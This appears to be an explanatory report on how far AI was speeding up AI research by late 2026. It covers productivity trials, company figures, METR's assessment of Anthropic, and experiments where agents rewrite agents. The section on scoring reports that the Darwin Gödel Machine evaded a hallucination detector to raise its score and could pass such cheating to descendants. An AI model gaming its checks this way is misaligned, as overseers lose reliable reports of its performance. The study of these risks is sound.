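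Anthropic has tested models' taste using its researchers' everyday work. It found 129 moments in their sessions with Claude from early 2026 when the researcher took a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

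These moments were picked because the researcher had chosen poorly, so any sensible alternative would look good. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment in research belonged to one of these two groups, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher more often than not only if the researcher chose poorly more than two thirds of the time. The judge may also have favoured ideas that resembled its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

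Models do worse when they have to choose between whole projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which ideas will work, as the weak-to-strong experiment showed.

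Research taste therefore seems to be several skills, which machines are acquiring at different speeds. Machines can already choose experiments as well as experts when given a clear problem and a good way to measure success. They are weaker at choosing the problem and at telling a real result from luck.

Choosing problems may take up very little of a laboratory's time, in which case Amdahl's law suggests that leaving this task to people would hardly slow the rest of the work. But the law covers only the time a decision takes, not the consequences of getting it wrong. A director might spend one afternoon a year choosing the main research project. If a machine made that choice badly, the laboratory would waste a year's work to save that afternoon.

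### Computing for experiments

Even with unlimited researchers and perfect judgment about what to try, a laboratory would still need chips to run its experiments. How much this need holds research back depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher can answer some questions by reasoning or with a small test, but others may need a training run nearly as large as those used for the biggest models.

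Whitfill and Wu used companies' past choices to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If computing can easily replace researchers, companies should have bought much more of it per employee in response. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they responded. If it is 2, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing leads companies to use 2% more computing per employee.

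Running many more AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is above 1, because extra researchers can then make up for a shortage of computing. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They then tried a second version, which replaces computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

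The two estimates disagree because one uses the price of computing, which fell, and the other uses the price of a large experiment, which rose. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment on that scale costs ten times as much as before. Over the decade, companies shifted their spending from staff towards computing. In the first estimate, they were buying more computing as it got cheaper, which suggests that it could replace people. In the second, they were spending more on large experiments even though these were getting more expensive relative to salaries, which suggests that companies couldn't do without the experiments.

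Neither estimate is reliable. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of what they used for training, at every company in every year. They based this on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, the assumption means that the number of large experiments never changes, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if that number did change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with about 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In the first version, the elasticity fell below 1, from 2.58 to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way.

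Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing each team gets and compare the results. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less.

The weak-to-strong method worked on small models but not on Claude Sonnet 4, as one would expect if research needs large experiments, though this was only one trial of one method. Two findings by Jaffe and Sherburn point the other way. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it got 1.38 times as much out of the same computing, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. They also found that newer models are better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, and a laboratory doesn't need to run an experiment if it already knows the result.

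Small experiments could also stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the right answer, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the resources one full-size test would need. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind only raises the ceiling, unless machines keep getting better at learning from small tests.

Better taste also gets more progress from the same computing, and Jaffe and Sherburn calculate how this would change the economic condition for self-sustaining progress. In a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress would sustain itself if making a model one index point better is worth at least as much as running 21% more copies of it. Most of the earlier range of 15% to 30% meets this threshold. If a third of the money still goes to people, only the upper half of the range is high enough,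 and if experiments also take more than about 30% of the money, none of it is. These results assume that taste improves as quickly in full-scale research as it has on a single chip with a reliable score.

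## What AI contributed to AI research by late 2026

The clearest test of how much AI speeds up AI research would be to ban AI in one of two identical laboratories and compare their models a year later. No company is likely to do that, so people have used other measures: how long programmers take to do single jobs, how much code a company writes, how many tasks its agents finish and how fast its models improve. The last measure is the most relevant, because the research aims to produce better models. It is also the hardest to attribute to AI, because models improve for many reasons at once.

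### A trial from early 2025

METR came closest to the ideal experiment with a small study in 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on established open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer chose real jobs from a to-do list, split the big ones into tasks of an hour or two, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, and when they were allowed AI, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints METR's summary.

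In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

This result is of little use as a measurement of current AI, because the models are long out of date and the developers knew their own code so well that a model had little to add. The finding about self-reports is less dated because it is about people. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, these developers spent about 119 minutes with it and believed they had spent about 80. They thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were judging their own work, which they knew well.

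METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this lowered the measured benefit, since the people who stayed away were probably the ones who gained most. Lower pay and poor records of working time also made the data worse. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the results in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks where developers had expected it to help a lot. If developers kept such tasks out of the trial, the average would be too low. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its data are "only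 very weak evidence" of how much.

### Anthropic's code and surveys

Companies publish much larger figures about themselves. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is probably a slight undercount, because the company can't trace all of Claude's code. But the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress, just as a typist who types up everything a novelist dictates may get the book out only a few weeks sooner.

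In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere the company compares the eightfold figure with 2021 to 2025, which can agree only roughly with the 2024 comparison because output was already climbing in 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. AI-written code can be longer than a person's while doing the same thing. Many of the company's staff also thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, and only about as good by mid-2026.

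When code takes less effort to write, people also take on different jobs. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were worth having, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

Kwa tries to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research as a whole. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on coding, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else. Suppose also that research needs coding and everything else in fixed proportions, as a sandwich needs bread and filling. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would then at most double the research, which would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff merged eight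 times as much, so on these assumptions the proportions are not fixed. A standard formula that lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

or 2.8 times as much research per person, according to METR (2026), which published the note. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One reader objected that a team with cheap code may simply try out more product ideas and find good ones about as often as before. Most of the extra code then goes into ideas that come to nothing, and the eightfold figure implies very little about research.

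In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this estimate means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The essay calls that very unlikely. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat less than fourfold, partly because of METR's findings on self-reports.

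METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that its models could not automate research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it.

Even people who judge their speed correctly may gain less from AI than that speed suggests. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure. People who can make slides in a third of the time, for example, tend to make more slides, and the extra ones may add little value. Looking back to March 2025, participants estimated that AI was then raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. At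 that time, METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed down a different group of people. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than others did.

### Finished tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks lines of code too, but it has also measured how often its agents finish their tasks. By its count, in October 2026 the agents completed without help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. OpenAI's figure for March was 23%. The 46% is an average across different kinds of work, and the agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models.

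An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the failed tasks by hand, each task takes just under two hours on average, so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. At March's 23% success rate, it would go only 1.1 times as fast. If explaining and checking took an hour and a half, even the October agents would make the researcher slightly slower, much as AI slowed the developers in METR's first trial. The agent saves time whenever its success rate is higher than the fraction of the task's usual time spent explaining and checking.

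The success rates have weaknesses too. OpenAI said in September that an AI system judges whether an agent succeeded, and that the analysis leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to keep back the tasks that agents get wrong. In the six months to July, researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

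Usage has grown even faster than success. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, which had risen to $2,400 in OpenAI's November figures. A laboratory can use more AI without getting more research done, however. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway.

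A change in how OpenAI's researchers get technical help may be better evidence. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them and used the time to improve its systems. The number of questions on one of the main technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. So AI had taken over work that people who build AI used to do, and at least some of them moved on to more useful work.

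Real research is still much harder for these systems than tests are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length predicted from benchmarks. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Rising test scores are therefore uncertain evidence of faster research, though the most thorough study so far partly relies on them.

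### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic could decline requests and did not give METR unrestricted access to its systems or its unreleased models.

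METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this figure very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how it combines hundreds of tests, most of them internal, into one score for each of about 300 models. Like a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers, it estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Passing a test that most others fail therefore raises a model's score more, and no model has to take every test. To check for acceleration, one fits a straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second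 slope by the first.

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only statistical error. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

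The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is only catching up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its own scores the better guide. The evidence METR could publish does not show which explanation is right.

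Another possibility is a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit one big step at Claude Mythos and no other change. METR's graph also includes unreleased models, which kept improving quickly after the step. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. The jump may therefore account for part of the 1.9, but probably not all of it.

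The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, and would have improved about 1.2 times as fast without AI's added help. This comparison leaves out any contribution AI made before October 2025, which is already part of the earlier rate.

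METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Progress in models has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People had found a better way to train models, which can be explained without assuming that AI helped. Another such discovery in 2025 or 2026 would look the same on the graph.

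METR's case for AI as the cause rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question of cause.

Researchers' earlier expectations and Anthropic's own estimates make the result more believable. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies the question, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had also been cautious in public. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that, in the private version of the same report, the central estimate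 was just below two and Anthropic admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. These estimates and METR's all come from the same company's data, so they are not independent, but they suggest that METR did not exaggerate what it saw.

Further progress will be harder to measure. Anthropic was less confident in its August judgement because its models had begun to reach the top of its most concrete tests, where further improvement no longer shows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure in METR's tests of public models.

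### From faster progress to faster research

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why models can improve twice as fast only if the people who build them work much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing and partly because researchers find better methods. If each used to provide half of the progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to provide three times as much as before to double the total. If methods used to provide two thirds, they have to provide 2.5 times as much.

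Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the sense of the formula Kwa applied to code, making researchers work four times as fast only doubles the rate of discovery, and tripling it requires them to work nine times as fast. The table shows the same steps for several of METR's figures, assuming that methods used to provide half the progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

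| How much faster models improve | How much faster methods must improve | How much faster researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the 7.8 falls to about 6. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times for late 2026, to allow for good ideas running out sooner when people find them faster, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. "10 times" here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which achieves much more than hiring ten times as many researchers would.

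The conversion magnifies any error, turning METR's already wide range of 1.3 to 3 into one of 2.6 to 25. The assumption that work and computing matter equally is a convenience, and attempts to estimate how well one can replace the other have given contradictory answers.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 12 times in informal polls, surprisingly close to the calculated 10. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to agree.

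The calculation is more useful in reverse. The fourfold gain in the March survey would make models improve 1.5 times as fast, and Kwa's figure of 2.8 would make them improve 1.3 times as fast. So even a sceptical view of how much AI speeds up individuals' work implies some overall acceleration, roughly at the lower end of METR's range.

### Whether these systems are still below human level

METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. Even so, they were apparently speeding up the arrival of their successors a great deal. This is the best evidence so far that machines can contribute heavily to a successor that they could not design alone. The size of the contribution is uncertain, but METR's 80% figure is no longer the only evidence that it exists. OpenAI's agents finish some tasks unaided, its researchers need less help from colleagues,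 and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Whether the gains have begun to sustain themselves is a separate question, which depends on the economic condition that Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

How capable a model must be to be useful depends on the job and on how people set it up. In messy work, where a person has to read everything the model produces, it may need to be quite good before it saves any time. This may be why the tools of early 2025 slowed good programmers down and the acceleration came only with much more capable models. Someone could take that timing as evidence for a general ability threshold, but weaker models were useful earlier in jobs where a quick test could catch their mistakes. AlphaEvolve, for example, was already saving Google computing resources in 2025 with models no better than those behind the programming tools.

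The systems of late 2026 are still below human level when compared with a competent researcher, who would presumably finish far more than 46% of the tasks that take researchers two to four hours, and who could be trusted with a large training run. This comparison is fairer than one with most people, who could not do any of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to their agents. Whether the systems are below human level matters here because, if they were not, their contribution would prove nothing about weaker machines. However, "sub-human-level" now fits them only for the job as a whole, and fits poorly for many of its parts.

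The case that machines of less than human intelligence can help design their successors doesn't depend entirely on where one draws this line. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at or needed help with 77% of those tasks. That same month, Anthropic's researchers reported their fourfold gain. They probably overestimated it, but even half that gain would be a large contribution from systems that couldn't have done the research alone.

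## Experiments in which AI agents rewrite AI agents

AI can speed up a company's research without being able to improve its own design, because people decide what to do with its work. In several experiments, researchers instead give an AI agent the code of another agent, or its own, and let it make changes for days or weeks without human help. They then check whether the new version is better, and sometimes whether it is also better at making improvements.

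### The loop

Most of these experiments repeat the same steps:

1. An agent proposes a change to some part of an AI system.
2. A program runs the changed version on a set of tasks.
3. The program scores the results.
4. It keeps the new version or discards it, and the next round starts from what it has kept.

AlphaEvolve uses much the same method on other code, such as a rule for assigning work in a data centre, rather than on its own design.

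The easiest part of an agent to change is the harness, the code around a language model that gives it instructions and tools, manages its memory and determines what happens next. A better harness can help the agent get more done without making the model more intelligent.

Other loops change the model itself. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model sets problems and another learns by solving them. The first copy is rewarded most when the second succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems from being too easy or too hard. A small model gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests this way, but after a few rounds the answers it was learning from got worse and its performance fell.

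In another system, SEAL, the model turns a new text into training examples and suggests how to train on them, and a program then adjusts the model's weights. Two rounds of practice at this raised the model's accuracy on questions about new texts from 32.7% to 47.0%. But each suggestion requires another training run and another test, so progress is slow and takes a lot of computation. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) instead has a model edit its own weights directly and repair a damaged copy of itself.

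The procedure for making changes can change too. *RecurSciBench* (2026) cites HyperAgents, a system that can modify its own strategy for improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Schmidhuber's theory, a Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The experiment started with one programming agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

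The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child tries 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents try 200 tasks in total.

Any child agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, so an idea that looks bad at first can still lead to better agents later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

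The original agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

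The language model stayed the same throughout, so all of the improvement came from the harness. The new harness also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model, solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the new one. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, where the score rose only from 20% to 24.5%.

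Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so a better programming agent should also be better at rewriting itself. To check this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues did another run in which the original agent made every change, instead of agents modifying themselves. The archive and the tests worked as before. The scores rose but soon levelled off, and the best agent reached 39%, according to Huxiu.

So 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench did not need a better improver, and the other 11 may be due to one. That 11-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone, and runs also differ in which good ideas they happen to find.

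Another run had no archive, so each agent had to build on the latest working version. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent, but not to the best proprietary ones.

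### Eight days of AIDE²

The start-up Weco built AIDE², a system to improve agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target or improving another agent's harness. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code.

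Weco took two precautions against misleading scores. It gave every version of the research agent the same budget in dollars, so that no version could do better just by spending more. The agent could see one score as it worked, but the system used a hidden score on separate data to decide whether to keep the new version.

The system ran for eight days without human intervention. It tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

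The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final one kept several approaches going and, every five steps, tried a different approach on its best solution so far. It also worked from a short summary instead of its full history, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more money for experiments. Another change, a rule meant to avoid picking a solution with a lucky high score, never affected which solution the agent picked.

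Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on tasks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites:

| Test (higher is better) | Original agent | Version from step 47 | Final version (step 85) | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
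| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Each row has its own scale. The final version clearly beats the engineers' agent in the programming contests, but its lead on research code is well within the margin of error. The weather result is the most surprising because none of the original tasks resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from a single problem. Most of the improvement occurred by step 47, and that version did slightly better than the final one on two of the four tests.

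Weco also looked for false gains. It asked the agents to speed up small programs that do calculations on graphics chips and showed them only how fast each program ran by itself. It then used the programs to train real models. A gain counted as false if less than half of the speed-up remained in training or the program crashed. This happened in 55% of cases with the original agent, 39% with the engineers' agent and 32% with the final one. The drop is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but 32% is still high.

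Weco calls the process recursive self-improvement, but the eight-day run doesn't fully meet the definition used here, because the improved agent never took over the rewriting. The engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made every rewrite, starting each time from the latest accepted version. Each improvement therefore gave it better code to work from but didn't make it better at improving that code.

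### A test for recursive gain

One way to test whether a system has become better at improving other systems is to give the original and improved versions the same budget to improve identical copies of a third system. If the copy modified by the improved version does better on unseen tasks, that version has become better at making improvements. If the improved version only does better on ordinary tasks itself, it has not. For gains to compound, each later generation would have to outperform its predecessor on this test by a margin that doesn't shrink.

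Weco ran what it calls the "ignition test". In three runs, the engineers' agent spent 50 steps rewriting the version from step 47. In three others, the step-47 version did the rewriting itself. The average final score was 0.782 with the engineers' agent and 0.780 with the step-47 version. The step-47 version came close to its final score after about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent after about 40. But the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues do not claim that either was better or faster, and more runs would have been too expensive.

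The eight-day run had also ended at 0.778. All three figures may be close to the best score that any harness can get from Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside the research agent. If so, even a much better improver could have reached that score sooner but not gone much higher. A fairer test would use tasks with more room for improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine included an earlier version of the same test, with a more favourable result of 50% against 39%. The two results don't conflict, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's original improver was a bare agent with two tools and would have been fairly easy to surpass, while AIDE² had to compete with two years of engineering.

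According to Huxiu, Weco uses a scale to rate claims of self-improvement. At level 1, self-improvement gives better value than human engineering. At level 2, the improved agent is also better at improving agents. At level 3, progress keeps speeding up on the same budget. Weco claims only level 1 for AIDE².

The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. Systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but the studies do not show that self-improvement accelerates reliably.

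### Changing how a model learns

Training algorithms, the methods by which a model learns, may matter more than harnesses in the long run. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that recursive gains will have to come mainly from improving these algorithms. Faster code eventually reaches the limits of the hardware, and the supply of human text is finite. A better training algorithm makes every later training run more productive, including the run that produces the next agent.

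One benchmark gives an agent four hours with one powerful chip to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. A fresh computer then runs the new code from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and a hidden test scores the resulting model. A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing, 0.1 means it does as well as a model trained with the project's original algorithm, and 1 is the best score imaginable.

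Six AI systems, most of them tested at several levels of reasoning effort, averaged 0.166. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The agent made the project worse in 124 of the 290 attempts.

More than half of the entries changed only how the run went, such as its length, and not how the model learns. These averaged 0.126, while entries that did change how the model learns averaged 0.226. Much of that lead came from one task, and without it the averages are 0.128 and 0.182. In that task, a small model has to learn a puzzle about pushing boxes. The project used trial and error and solved 17% of the puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles with the best moves marked and trained the model on those, and it then solved all of the puzzles. This clever solution works only where a program can find the best moves.

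These scores look worse than they are, because a perfect score is impossible on some tasks. On one task, a score of 1 would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues didn't test human experts, so nobody knows what a good researcher would score after four hours.

The benchmark also doesn't test for recursive gain, because the trained models are never used to improve anything. It tests an earlier step, whether agents can improve the process that makes models, and they sometimes can, but not reliably. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the average from 0.094 to 0.196, mainly because agents more often tried to change how the model learns.

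### Why scoring is the weak point

A loop of this kind keeps the version with the highest score, which may not be the best version, partly because of luck. Suppose 99 rewrites are all exactly as good as the original, and each score has a random error of about 0.01. The luckiest rewrite will then look about 0.025 better, and a loop that selected by score alone would build on it. Some of AIDE²'s 0.075 rise in the hidden score could be luck of this kind, so its results on unseen tasks are better evidence.

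Cheating is a more serious problem, because an agent that raises its score by cheating can pass the method on to its descendants, and repeated rewriting can improve it. Huxiu reports that when the Darwin Gödel Machine was given the task of reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, it sometimes found a way around the program that detected them. This raised its score without making its answers more truthful.

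Hidden scores help with both problems. About a quarter of the working rewrites that AIDE² rejected had looked better than the current version on the score the agent could see. But how useful a hidden score is depends on the tasks it is based on, which people still have to choose.

Some gains disappear when an improved agent runs on a different language model. Scale AI moved the best results from VeRO, its test for agents that optimise other agents, to other models. New tools and workflows still helped, but rewritten instructions sometimes did worse than the originals, even though the optimisers tended to change instructions first.

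An agent's skill at making improvements is especially hard to score. Ashby's method of trying many ideas and keeping the best needs a quick test, but measuring this skill means letting the agent improve something, often over many rounds, and then testing the result. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges an agent partly by the success of its descendants. This is closer to the right measure, but it takes more computing than checking the agent's own score.

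### Is it ability or feedback?

A machine doesn't need human-level intelligence to improve some of its own design. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with an agent that failed four fifths of its programming tasks, but it successfully rewrote its own code. Eurisko produced only bugs when it changed its own control code. If this kind of work requires a minimum level of ability, language models had reached it by 2025.

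In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², the agents rewrote only the software around the model, so a defender of the threshold can reply that the intelligence is in the model itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that the fixed model limits what the Darwin Gödel Machine can do. The results from AI4AI-Bench weaken this reply somewhat, because agents below human level sometimes improved the training process too. Their success also rose gradually with reasoning effort, although a test of recent models can't establish whether much weaker ones would fail completely.

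The harness around a model affects results enough that it is hard to set a threshold by the model's intelligence alone. In the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE²'s final harness scored 1,858, slightly more than the 1,796 that the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the original harness on the same budget. Some runs with the original harness had stopped early because their prompts grew too long. In the machine-learning contests, the new harness barely helped Claude Fable 5, so it isn't a general substitute for a better model.

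The experiments provide some evidence that gains can feed back, but none that they compound. AIDE² accepted its improvements at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. This shows no sign of speeding up, but there was little reason to expect any because the editor never changed. In Burtsev's terms, σ probably rises quickly when a loop can change only the harness, because the easy improvements run out while the model stays the same. A laboratory can make further improvements possible by training a new model, which neither of these systems could do.

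## Whether a long coexistence would last if nobody enforced it

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine depended on people for better models. If people stopped finding better models, humans and machines might coexist for decades, with the machines still useful but limited. Governments could try to prolong this period by agreeing to pause AI development. It might also last without an agreement, because nobody knew how to make the machines more capable.

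### What would have to stay the same

A long coexistence could be stable in three senses:

- Machine ability stays put. Machines remain unable to design their successors alone, though they may get cheaper or better at other work.
- People keep control of what matters, such as the laws they live under, how their society spends its money and whether a machine stays switched on.
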